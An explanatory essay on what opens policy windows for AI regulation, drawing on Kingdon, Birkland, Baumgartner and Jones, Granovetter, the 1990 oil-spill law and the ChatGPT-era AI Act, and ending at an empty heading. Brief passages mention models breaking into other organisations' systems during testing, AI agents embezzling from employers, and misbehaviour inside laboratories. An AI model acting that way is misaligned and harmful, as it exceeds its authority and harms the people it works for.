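# Events that could trigger sudden AI policy change: cyberattacks, misaligned AI behaviour, harm to children and foreign advances

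## What a policy window is and what can open one

A policy window is a limited period in which a policy change that was politically out of reach becomes possible. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a legislature can leave a well-understood problem alone for years and then pass a law on it within months. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy have adopted the idea because many of them expect AI law to change in the same way. The events they think could open a window include a cyberattack that uses AI, an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions, harm to children, and a sudden advance by a rival country.

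### The oil-spill law of 1990

The US Oil Pollution Act is a useful first case because the bill was much older than the event that people credit for it. A committee of the House of Representatives held the first hearings on a comprehensive oil-spill bill in 1975. The bill would have made spillers liable for damage and set up an industry-financed fund to compensate victims. By 1989 the House had passed some version of it in five Congresses and the Senate had twice passed its own, but none had become law. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989), which Jones wrote while he chaired that committee, attributes the failure mainly to a dispute over whether the federal law should displace the states' own liability laws and clean-up funds (preemption). The dispute continued even after the Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons of oil off Brittany in 1978 and a well off Mexico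 leaked at least 125 million gallons from June 1979 onwards.

Jones introduced the bill again on 16 March 1989. Eight days later, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil into Alaskan waters. The final votes were 99–0 in the Senate and 360–0 in the House, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. President George H. W. Bush signed the act on 18 August 1990.

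The idea and the funding plan both predated the spill. In 1986 Congress had already approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel for the fund, to start once a liability law passed. After the spill, lawmakers seem to have become more willing to compromise, though not immediately. Three months later, Jones's committee was still voting 26 to 16 to preempt state liability laws. The final act left those laws in place, and Duncan Smith, the committee's Republican counsel at the time, told Mulkern (2010), for *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, that this was one of the last points to be resolved. House negotiators also had to drop two international treaties on liability limits that the Senate would not accept, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Conferees Break Deadlock on Oil Spill Bill* (1990). The process took almost seventeen months, and NOAA's timeline lists ten more spills in that period, three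 of them within two days, so it is hard to say how much the Exxon Valdez would have achieved alone.

### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of such episodes in 1984. He argued that three "streams" run through government more or less independently, contrary to the textbook picture in which officials notice a problem, commission options and choose the best.

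The problem stream consists of the conditions that policymakers believe they should fix. Most bad conditions never enter it. A condition may enter it because a statistic worsens, an existing programme is visibly failing, or something dramatic happens.

The policy stream consists of proposals. Specialists in agencies, universities, legislatures and lobby groups circulate, criticise and revise them, often for years or decades, until a few look both workable and acceptable to enough people. Kingdon called this "softening", which involves getting people used to the proposals as much as revising them.

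The politics stream concerns whether policymakers have a motive to act. It includes election results, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups and what elected officials believe the national mood to be.

A window opens when the streams meet, so that attention to a problem, a workable proposal and a reason to adopt it are present at once. Usually someone has to join them, and Kingdon calls that person a policy entrepreneur, an advocate inside or outside government who has worked on a proposal for years and attaches it to whichever problem has just gained attention. The solution is developed before the problem gains attention. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon's reason: once the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

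The oil bill fits this quite well. Jones was the entrepreneur, the text had been softening since 1975, and tankers kept causing the problem. The politics stream was unreliable. The Reagan administration opposed the bill from 1981 and changed its position only in 1984. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Mulkern that Bush, by contrast, wanted environmental credentials in 1989 for his re-election campaign.

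Windows can close because attention moves on, sometimes to a related problem. Around 1980, the toxic-waste scandal at Love Canal in New York State drew Congress towards hazardous waste, and negotiators removed the oil provisions from what became the Superfund law. Windows can also close because people leave or lose power. Senate leaders promised Jones's side quick action in the next Congress but then lost their majority. Chatham House, the London international-affairs institute, adds in its study of AI crises that interests become entrenched again once the first alarm has passed, and that a new crisis can displace the old one. The costs of a remedy also become clearer as its details are worked out, which usually reduces enthusiasm for it.

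Later scholars noted that Kingdon's account covers how an issue reaches the agenda more fully than how a bill becomes law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes how Nicole Herweg and colleagues addressed this by separating an "agenda window", in which a problem and a proposal come together, from a "decision window", in which someone assembles the votes. The oil bill passed through the agenda window repeatedly. AI bills can do the same, so a hearing or a committee vote is weak evidence that a law is coming.

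Signé also reports a deeper criticism, that the framework may describe events better than it predicts them. With hindsight, one can find three converging streams behind almost any law. Anyone who says that a particular shock opened a window therefore needs to explain what would have happened without it, which is not easy even in the oil case.

### Windows on the calendar

Policy windows can open on known dates as well as after disasters. Howlett's *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (1998) used data on mentions of issues in Canadian federal politics over time to examine how far agenda-setting there is routine. According to Cairney's summary, elections were the most frequent source of windows. The finding may not fully apply to Washington, because Canada has a parliamentary system in which an election can replace the whole government at once.

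Budget deadlines work in a similar way, because legislators must pass something and advocates can try to attach their bill. Jones's committee put its oil provisions into the House's budget package in 1986 and again in 1987. The liability provisions came out in negotiations with the Senate both times, but the tax survived in 1986. A scheduled window can therefore let advocates pass part of a policy when they can't pass all of it.

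The election calendar also affects how long an unscheduled window lasts. Smith explained that the 1990 act took a long time to develop because 1989 was not an election year, so Congress had time and used it. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the Senate's majority leader put off a vote on the response until September, and Mulkern found people worried that the November elections would weaken the desire to act. The US elections of November 2026 could likewise both open a window for AI policy and close one.

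### Birkland's focusing event

Unpredictable windows mostly come from what Kingdon called focusing events. He used the term loosely, for a crisis, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland has argued that this was too broad. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper that Birkland co-wrote, give the narrower definition from his book of 1997. It has five parts:

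- The event is "sudden", which rules out harms that build up over months or years.
- It is "relatively rare". People get used to what happens every week.
- One can reasonably call it harmful, or see it as "revealing the possibility of future harms". A near miss therefore counts.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on "a definable geographical area or community of interest", such as a stretch of coast or the parents of teenagers.
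- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously", so officials and companies have no time to settle on an account of it first.

Few AI events meet all of these criteria. The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 would clearly have met them if the attackers had used AI, which they are not known to have done. It infected more than 200,000 computers within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel procedures. The attack was abrupt and unusual, it had identifiable victims, and ministers learned of it at about the same time as patients.

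Warnings from AI companies are less likely than disasters to open a policy window. In spring 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, treats these statements as serious evidence of growing risk. The statements do reveal possible harm, but they appeared in a series of technical documents, which specialists read long before legislators do. In Kingdon's terms they are indicators, closer to a worsening statistic than to a sudden disaster such as a shipwreck.

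AI-generated scams and sexual images made without consent fail for another reason, which is that their harm, though well established, is frequent and scattered. The release of DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that showed how much less computing power a given level of performance now required, came closer because it was public and abrupt. Whether it was harmful depends on the observer, since a cheap model is good for most users but bad for an American official who counts on a US lead. AI misbehaviour inside a laboratory is also hard to classify, because the developer learns of it first and the public learns of it when the developer chooses to publish, unless a victim or an employee speaks earlier. In such cases, the disclosure may focus more attention than the incident did.

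The definition of a focusing event does not separate important events from trivial ones. Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will hold. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not meet the definition, because it was not sudden, experts expected it, and it was not confined to one place. Yet it had a profound effect on the agenda of Congress. School shootings capture attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research by Kristin O'Donovan, which found that single events tended not to open windows, and that windows opened instead as experience of a problem accumulated. That finding is hard to square with the popular view that a single disaster leads to a new law. It suggests a tipping point, where pressure that has built up slowly becomes enough to open a window.

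### Friedman and the ideas "lying around"

The economist Milton Friedman went further than Kingdon in the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, writing that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He concluded that the job of people like himself was to develop alternatives and keep them available until the politically impossible became inevitable.

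AI policy writers have turned this into a method. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay from early 2025, addresses people who have friendly meetings with congressional staff and then see nothing happen. It argues that policymakers agree with them in principle and are waiting for an occasion to act, and that nobody is secretly blocking them. It also argues that pressing a radical proposal too early makes the visitor seem ignorant of policymakers' constraints. The essay recommends publishing predictions of possible crises, drafting proposals for each, and, when a crisis arrives, pointing to the prediction and presenting the prepared proposals.

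In several US crises, the government's response drew on proposals written beforehand. The blogger gabsherm reports in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the 2008 bank rescue grew from a three-page Treasury proposal drafted months earlier. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, surveillance proposals that had lacked enough support became the core of the PATRIOT Act. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack came to light.

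These cases do show that legislators in a hurry reach for existing text, but they are weaker support for the method. As gabsherm concedes, the successful proposals in all three cases came through relationships inside government, whereas the advice is for outside advocates. A list of crises that produced laws also leaves out those in which a draft was available but was not enacted. The oil bill supplies several examples, since its text already existed when the Amoco Cadiz broke up and when the Mexican well blew out. A ready-made proposal looks close to necessary for fast legislation but is not sufficient, so much also depends on what makes a shock effective rather than merely terrible.

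Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change is also doubtful. The 2025 essay questions it, and one reader replied that the Trump administration had made many changes that nobody would have thought possible before, with no crisis to prompt them. Another reader pointed out that every faction, including the dishonest ones, keeps policy proposals ready for a crisis. A crisis can therefore just as well produce a law that the people who predicted the crisis would regret.

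### A political opening and a deadline

In debates on AI, "window" can also mean the period in which a change would still reduce the risk. This meaning has little to do with Kingdon's and really describes a deadline. A window in Kingdon's sense may open only after the harm has become irreversible, or while there is still too little evidence to know what a good law would contain.

Delay mattered little for oil spills. A liability law passed in 1980 would have covered ten more years of spills, but the one passed in 1990 worked no worse for being late. Gabsherm argues that most campaigns can lose and try again while the risk stays about the same, but that AI systems may go from fairly limited to dangerous within a few years. Bommasani and colleagues point out that early technical choices in the internet's history persisted after their risks had become clear. They also quote the International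 Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for proof may make mitigation impossible. How much delay matters for AI depends on how fast capabilities advance, and experts disagree significantly about that, according to the same report.

The clearest recent use of the second sense comes from Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September. The title uses "window" in Kingdon's sense, but the argument rests on a "closing window" for putting safeguards in place before AI outgrows the institutions meant to govern it. As evidence, Lehane cites the capability of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and the company's finding that AI agents can now do some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several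 days. He concludes that Congress should pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourns.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer. Lehane wants the rules to bind the few laboratories that build the most capable general-purpose models, and he would prefer that the federal government, rather than the states, require independent assessments. A large company can comply more easily with one national rulebook than with many state ones, and duties that also bind its closest rivals put it at little disadvantage against them. Lehane announced support for four California bills after the legislature had passed them, when only the governor's signature remained, and he acknowledges that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now backs. He attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

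OpenAI may be right even though it has a stake in the outcome, and some of its requests would burden the company itself. Lehane accepts that development may have to slow, and he wants companies to give prompt notice when their models break into another organisation's systems during testing. But OpenAI supplies much of the evidence that time is short, proposes the remedy, and helps determine how quickly time runs out by building the systems. Signé describes research by Shaleen Khanal and colleagues that calls the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs", able to work in all of Kingdon's streams at once. OpenAI fits that description well.

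### Who can act

The US Congress can bind the whole country and preempt state law. It is also the slowest of the American actors, because both chambers must agree on one text, most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president can veto the result. When Lehane wrote, several frontier safety proposals were taking shape in Congress, but it had not yet passed the mandatory national requirements he was asking for.

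The president can act within days by ordering federal agencies to use powers they already have. A later president can revoke such an order, as happened with Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, which covered large general-purpose models.

State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 that September, but states have continued to legislate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address frontier developers. Lehane hopes that states will converge on common safeguards for Congress to adopt later. Whether Congress should instead override state laws is a dispute over preemption, like the one that held up the oil bill for fourteen years.

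Outside the United States, the European Union has gone furthest with a single statute, its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models. Amending it takes time because the European Commission must propose changes and both the European Parliament and the member governments must agree to them. In the United Kingdom, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants, so a new AI law would depend mostly on the government's willingness to act. China's central agencies can issue binding rules on AI services without a contested vote in a legislature. A shock there could lead to regulation quickly, but the Communist Party's leadership would decide whether an event counted as a shock.

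## A single dramatic moment and a tipping point after gradual change

The oil-spill law of 1990 followed both a disaster and fourteen years of work in Congress, so it fits two accounts of how policy changes. One is a dramatic moment, when one event by itself shifts attention and policy within days or weeks. The other is a tipping point, when pressure that has built up slowly becomes enough to cause change, with or without a notable final event.

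If the trigger is a single dramatic moment, attention should jump from a low level and then fall quickly, because most people are reacting to the news and had no earlier interest in the subject. Attention should climb for months or years before a tipping point, and fade slowly afterwards.

People probably also act for different reasons in the two cases. After a shock, many people act at once because of the event, and some stop as they forget it. Near a tipping point, people respond to one another, so a small group can grow into a majority without further news. A dramatic moment also leaves only days or weeks to act, which in practice means using text that someone has already drafted. Gradual change allows more time to prepare, although nobody knows when the tipping point will come.

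How long a law will last is harder to predict. A law that follows a long build-up should have more committed supporters, and so should last longer. But a law passed in a hurry can also last if it sets up an agency or a fund that continues after the public loses interest.

### Ignored signals and late corrections

In the early 1990s, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed an explanation for why policy stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

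*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts its explanation from limited attention. A government copes with thousands of issues by leaving most of them to small communities of specialists, while Congress and the president deal with a few at a time. The specialists bargain and make small adjustments. Sometimes one interest dominates such a community, usually helped by a widely accepted image of the subject. Civilian nuclear power held this position while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, but began to lose it when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. When an image changes like this, outsiders feel entitled to intervene, and most of them want change. They may also create new institutions, which can keep the new policy in place after they leave.

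Meanwhile, policy drifts away from the conditions it is supposed to address. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, argue that policymakers seldom weigh all the available indicators and instead focus on one or two. Errors accumulate until policymakers have to correct them all at once, and the correction often goes too far. American policymakers already had plenty of information that something was wrong at Abu Ghraib in Iraq before the photographs of prisoner abuse appeared, but the vividness of the photographs made them treat it as important.

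Jones and Baumgartner tested the argument with a simulation of a million periods. In each period, a signal drawn at random from a bell curve represents the need for policy to move. A threshold, C, represents how hard it is to get anything through the institutions. If the signal plus the pressure left over from earlier periods exceeds C, policy responds in full. Otherwise policy moves by only a fraction of the signal (λ, which can be zero), and the rest carries over to the next period. A later signal in the opposite direction can cancel the leftover pressure, so a problem can "blow over".

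Although the signals follow a bell curve, most policy changes are tiny, few are moderate and some are enormous, and this pattern becomes more extreme as C rises. Yearly changes in US federal spending from 1947 to 2003 follow much the same pattern. The real budget changes were more extreme than the simulated ones, probably in part because the simulation left out bandwagons, in which each change encourages the next.

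This complicates any attempt to explain laws by the events that came before them. One can usually find an event behind any single burst of policy, but Jones and Baumgartner argue that outside events cannot explain the whole pattern, since a government that responded to all of them in proportion would produce changes whose sizes followed a bell curve. Their evidence concerns budgets, which are easier to measure than statutes, so the argument applies only loosely to AI law.

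A sudden law can have a sudden or a gradual cause. In their account of punctuated equilibrium, Baumgartner and colleagues write that a burst of policy change can follow "a mighty blow" or minor events that add up, much as one more grain can start a landslide on a pile of sand.

Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of the US Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968. Crime had been rising and riots had broken out in major cities. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings all peaked together. Congress passed the act, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The researchers conclude that nobody can say whether press coverage, public concern or congressional hearings were the main cause, because each increased the others.

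The threshold for government action also depends on the stage of the policy process. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found more friction at later stages in all three. A shock may therefore lead to hearings without being large enough to produce a statute.

### Thresholds and cascades

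Accumulated pressure is hard to measure because much of it consists of people who would act if enough others did. A senator might support an AI bill with twenty co-sponsors but not the same bill with two. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard model of such situations. It defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

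Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, and the others have thresholds of 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, and the person at 1 joins. There are now two rioters, so the person at 2 joins as well. This continues until all 100 have joined.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person at 0 would still break a window, but nobody else would join a single rioter, so the riot would end with one participant.

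Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. The original crowd stops at 100 per cent and the altered one at 1 per cent, although the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

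To extend the example to triggers, suppose a minor event brings in one of the two people who now have a threshold of 2. That makes two rioters, so the other person with a threshold of 2 joins, then the person with a threshold of 3, and eventually everyone. The event directly moved one person, but an observer would probably credit it with all 99 who joined after the window broke.

So a count of a bill's current supporters, or a poll of average opinion, is a poor guide to how close a legislature is to acting. The basic model assumes that people never change their thresholds, withdraw after joining or organise against the riot. Legislators do all of these things, and opposition to a bill can cascade too.

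### How much credit a shock deserves

This invented example shows how a shock and a gradual build-up combine. Pressure for a law starts at 40 points and rises by 5 a month, and the law passes when pressure reaches 100. A shock adds 30 points, but only in the month when it occurs.

| Month | Pressure without a shock | Pressure with a shock that month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 85 | The shock fails |
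| 7 | 75 | 105 | The shock succeeds |
| 12 | 100 | not needed | The law passes anyway |

The shock is the same size in months 3 and 7, so its size cannot explain why it leads to the law in month 7 but not in month 3. The law would have passed in month 12 without the shock, so a shock in month 7 brings it forward by five months and is only part of its cause. People would still credit the shock with the law, since attention would jump and the law would follow.

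The result depends on a failed shock's lasting effect. If 10 of its 30 points remained after month 3, the law would pass in month 10 even without another shock. If the failure instead taught opponents how to organise, the law could pass later than month 12 or never. No one can do this calculation for an actual bill, because real pressure has no agreed unit and the threshold moves when an election changes who holds power.

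### Risk awareness moments

Some AI governance researchers avoid choosing between the two routes by using the term "risk awareness moment". It means a point after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme AI risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. Extreme risks are those of global catastrophe or worse, whether from accidents, misuse or the way competition shapes AI development. The measures could include national regulation, unilateral action by security agencies, or agreements between countries or companies.

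Different measures need the support of different people. An agreement between a few AI companies might need only their leaders, whereas a national law needs people in government and perhaps the public. One group can therefore reach its tipping point years before another.

The concern in a risk awareness moment can arise suddenly or build up through many small changes of opinion. It can come from an AI failure or from something social, such as an influential book. The term is therefore broader than "warning shot", which is an event short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. A warning shot may fail to convince anyone, and a risk awareness moment may happen without one.

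Such a moment may also never come, for instance if AI advances too fast for the public to change its mind. Concern would not guarantee a policy change either. Governments that agree on the danger may still not trust each other to keep an agreement, and people who grasp how powerful AI could become may decide that its benefits justify the risk.

The definition is difficult to apply in practice because it identifies the moment by what has become possible, which is hard to know until someone tries. A failed bill might mean that concern was still too low, or that concern was high but the bill was bad.

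### Why gradual progress can dull alarm

Gradual change may not build pressure as it does in the invented example, where pressure rises every month because people keep count of each new reason for concern. People tend to judge the present against what they have recently become used to, so a change that would have alarmed them all at once may hardly register when it arrives in small steps. Psychologists call this habituation, and advocates of AI regulation call it frog-boiling, after the untrue story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies.

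Experiments on climate change by Rachit Dubey and colleagues give some support to the idea. People felt more urgency when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a temperature curve. People can adjust their idea of normal as temperatures change steadily, while a lake that stops freezing gives them a clear before and after. How far this applies to AI is uncertain, especially for legislators, who have staff and lobbyists to remind them of old problems.

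The AI policy writer Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, applies a similar argument to jobs. Consulting and software firms might hire slightly fewer people in each cohort, and new companies might create slightly fewer jobs. No single month would be bad enough to make headlines, and by the time enough people had lost out to form a political force, it would be too late for a law to prevent the harm. Leicht also thinks that near misses, such as a suspicious seller refusing at the last minute to supply a pathogen to an AI agent, seldom have political effects. Near misses can be focusing events in Birkland's sense, but most near misses involving AI would interest few people outside the field.

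Habituation can make a shock necessary for a law to pass. If people in the invented example get used to each monthly increase after eight months, so that it no longer adds to the pressure, pressure reaches 80 in month 8 and stays there. The law then never passes without a shock, but the shock in month 7 still succeeds. In the original version, the same shock only made the law pass sooner. Much of the disagreement about whether AI policy must wait for a disaster is about whether people keep count of old concerns or get used to them.

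People could also get used to shocks. Leicht argues that the first shock to bring AI to a policymaker's attention will matter most, because the parties will have taken positions and drafted laws before later ones happen. That is plausible, although in the oil case a later, smaller spill led to policy change when earlier ones had not.

### ChatGPT and the window of 2022–2024

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and political attention to AI rose sharply. R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) reports that within a year AI went from getting little notice in Washington to being one of the most prominent technology issues in Congress. No disaster had occurred, but the release had shown many people what the technology could do. In February 2023 the New York Times put a columnist's conversation with "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search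 engine, on its front page. A former congressional staffer, writing for the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, recalls being unprepared for what happened. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large language models.

Attention therefore rose suddenly at first, as it would after a single dramatic moment, although the effect of ChatGPT is hard to separate from that of later events. But neither Congress nor the European Union passed an AI law within weeks, and policy results differed greatly from place to place.

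EU officials were already working on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act nineteen months earlier. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) at Harvard describes the draft as having a significant gap, because it did not address general-purpose AI, and says that ChatGPT arrived in time for the European Parliament to fill it. But Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* reports that the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents the member governments, suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI in November 2021, and that the French presidency took this further in 2022. By late 2022 the member governments had agreed that providers should have some obligations. Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* reports that Dragos Tudorache, a member of the Parliament, had also argued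 before ChatGPT's release that the law must cover the new models.

ChatGPT seems to have affected how strict the rules were. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) explains that the governments' earlier versions tied the duties to high-risk uses. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT, whatever their risk category. ChatGPT accounts for roughly the difference between those texts at most, and it may account for less, since Tudorache and others might have won similar rules without it. The Parliament passed the act in March 2024.

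Congress had no such text. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, covers 28 hearings in 2023. Lawmakers began the year by playing deepfake audio clips and discussing a new federal agency for AI, and ended it by examining specific harms and remedies sector by sector. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, also held closed-door forums to educate senators. Yet *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), written that October by the law firm Covington, found no consensus on what a law should contain or how to write it. ChatGPT's arrival corresponds to month 7 of the invented example in Brussels and month 3 in Washington.

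Evidence from Sweden suggests that public debate about AI can grow while elected officials remain fairly quiet. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 opinion articles about AI from Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics had written 31 of them and politicians only 14. The articles put more emphasis on near-term risks from 2022 onwards. The sample is small, and the paper calls its findings preliminary. Swedish politicians could also leave the matter to the EU.

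Leicht concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024) that the window had been too small for safety advocates' ambitions. California's SB 1047 had failed and left an organised opposition. Joe Biden's executive order was in danger. The AI Act had passed, but it had used up political goodwill and its effect on the most advanced models was doubtful. Leicht counted Britain as an exception, because the new Labour government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments.

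Leicht's explanation is that advocates asked for rules on dangers that had not yet appeared. The rules would have imposed costs on companies at once but brought voters no benefit for years. Warnings about AI-assisted bioweapons made some officials feel more urgency than later evidence supported, which hurt the credibility of the people who gave the warnings. Leicht would have put the effort into government bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes, which test advanced models and advise on them. Such bodies meet less resistance and can build expertise before the next window opens. Punctuated equilibrium theory also holds that new institutions outlast the attention that created them, although an institute can lose its powers when the government changes.

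The argument depends on another policy window opening before the worst harm. Leicht accepts that the argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, with no large warning shots first. Advocates who expected only one chance were right to ask for a lot, and by that reasoning perhaps should have asked for more.

Events since then support Leicht only in part. Biden's order is gone, as he feared, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a federal shift towards deregulation. But California and New York have since adopted laws on frontier developers, and other states have also passed AI laws. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* gives one state AI law in 2016, 49 by 2023 and 131 in the following year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that, by 1 July, more than half of the states had together enacted over 100 more that year. If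 ChatGPT had been only a passing shock, this activity should have declined by now. However, the rise began before ChatGPT, and many of the laws have little to do with the risks Leicht had in mind.

### Telling the two apart

While events are still unfolding, the best place to look is the period before attention peaks. Sornette illustrates this with Amazon book sales in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*. One book jumped from a rank in the 2,000s to sixth place in less than 12 hours after the New York Times praised its author's research. Another book, which had no such article, climbed slowly to its peak and then declined at almost the same pace; the rise and fall took about four months. Someone who saw only the peaks could easily think both were sudden hits.

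Researchers can examine attention to a policy issue in the same way, using the three measures from the 1968 crime case: press coverage, the share of people who name the issue as the most important problem, and the number of hearings. If these measures were flat until the event, the event probably caused the rise, but if they were already climbing, the event came during an existing trend.

How quickly attention fades is a less reliable sign. Sornette reports on about 140 bestsellers whose sales after the peak fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^p, where t is the time since the peak. The exponent p was about 0.7 after an outside shock and about 0.4 after a slow build-up. Ten days after the peak, sales would be at about 20 per cent of their first-day level after a shock and 40 per cent after a build-up. Sornette's explanation is that slow word of mouth reaches more of the network, so interest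 lasts longer. But Lambiotte and Ausloos, in *Endo- vs. Exo-genous shocks and relaxation rates in book and music "sales"*, studied 111 sales shocks and found the opposite, with interest fading about twice as fast after a build-up. They also found that sales settled at a different level than before the shock. For policy, that level may be more useful than the speed of decline. If the numbers of hearings and bills are still well above their old levels several months later, something more than the event is probably sustaining them.

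Who changed position, and in what order, also helps distinguish a shock from a cascade. After a shock, many people should change position within days and cite the event. In a cascade, they change one after another, and the later ones tend to cite the earlier ones. Public explanations can mislead, because a politician who changed sides for other reasons may still cite the latest disaster as the most convenient explanation.

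Once a law has passed, comparing its drafts from before and after the event usually shows more about the event's influence than the speeches do. The event cannot have produced a clause that was already in the earlier draft, though it may be the reason the clause passed. Comparing places also helps. ChatGPT became available in Brussels and Washington at about the same time, so its release alone cannot explain why one passed a law and the other did not. Earlier events of the same kind are useful too. If a shock of similar or greater size did not lead to a similar law, as with the Amoco Cadiz oil spill, then something other than the size of the shock must have changed since.

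The hardest test is estimating when the law would have passed without the event. A scheduled vote or an agreed text can narrow the estimate, but sometimes the record supports very different answers. The House's repeated votes for an oil-spill bill could be evidence that the law was bound to pass soon, or that the dispute over preemption would have kept blocking it.

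## What decides whether a shock changes policy

Where a shock happens and whom it hurts can matter more than its size. One obvious reason the Amoco Cadiz oil spill did not prompt Congress to act is that it happened off France.

In 2026 a group of researchers who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI more capable than all humans) tried to list every criterion a warning shot must meet to produce effective action, and proposed eight. They applied seven of these to pandemics, several military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, and concluded that there may well never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

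### The eight criteria

The event must be likely, because people waiting for evidence of danger will keep waiting if nothing happens. Leicht suggests that small disasters may not come before large ones, because safeguards on AI models may become good enough to stop amateurs but not a determined, well-funded group. The first serious harm could then be very large. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Others expect many visible failures on the way, such as AI agents that embezzle money from their employers.

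A shock must also come early enough for a response to prevent the larger danger. A late shock can still produce a law, but the law will not do what its supporters wanted. Some shocks also use up the remaining time by keeping governments busy for years while AI companies carry on much as before.

The researchers call the third criterion "visceral". An event that only specialists can interpret won't move the people whose support a legislature needs. How many people must be moved depends on the policy. Suppose AI systems wrote control software that let one drone defeat ten others running the best earlier software. Generals would pay attention even if the public ignored the demonstration, and their support is enough for some military policies.

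Suddenness matters because people get used to gradual change. In 2017, the US military began developing its Maven Smart System, which uses AI to analyse data from many sensors. About 80,000 personnel now use it. Vision models are said to have made targeting ten times as fast, and language models to have made it five times faster again. These changes might have alarmed people if they had all arrived in one week, but they looked like ordinary modernisation because they were spread over nine years.

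The event must also be unexpected, since people have no reason to revise their beliefs when they see what they already predicted. It probably has to fall well outside what they thought plausible, or they will put it down to bad luck. This is in tension with the advice to publish predictions of a crisis beforehand, because the crisis will surprise fewer people if a prediction spreads widely enough.

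Attribution is the belief that AI caused the event. The belief does not have to be correct, but without it policymakers will aim the remedy at something else. If armed robots put down a riot in a wealthy democracy, for instance, people might blame the police department and the robots' manufacturer, and Congress might restrict police equipment but not the companies whose AI research made the robots possible.

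Backlash is a hostile public response to further AI development. Without it, a government may react to harm from AI by buying more AI. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 ground-robot missions in the first quarter of 2026, and the country's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent. Citizens of other countries who see robots destroyed in place of soldiers are likely to want their own army to use robots too.

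Finally, a response must be available and have a well-placed advocate. This is Kingdon's policy stream, but the researchers also ask whether governments have already tried easier policies and found them ineffective. This matters because legislators in a hurry usually choose whatever is ready and looks easy, so a ready-made proposal for a strict law can lose to one for a weak law. The researchers left this criterion out when they assessed particular events because they thought it had little to do with the event itself.

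### Why the goal changes the criteria

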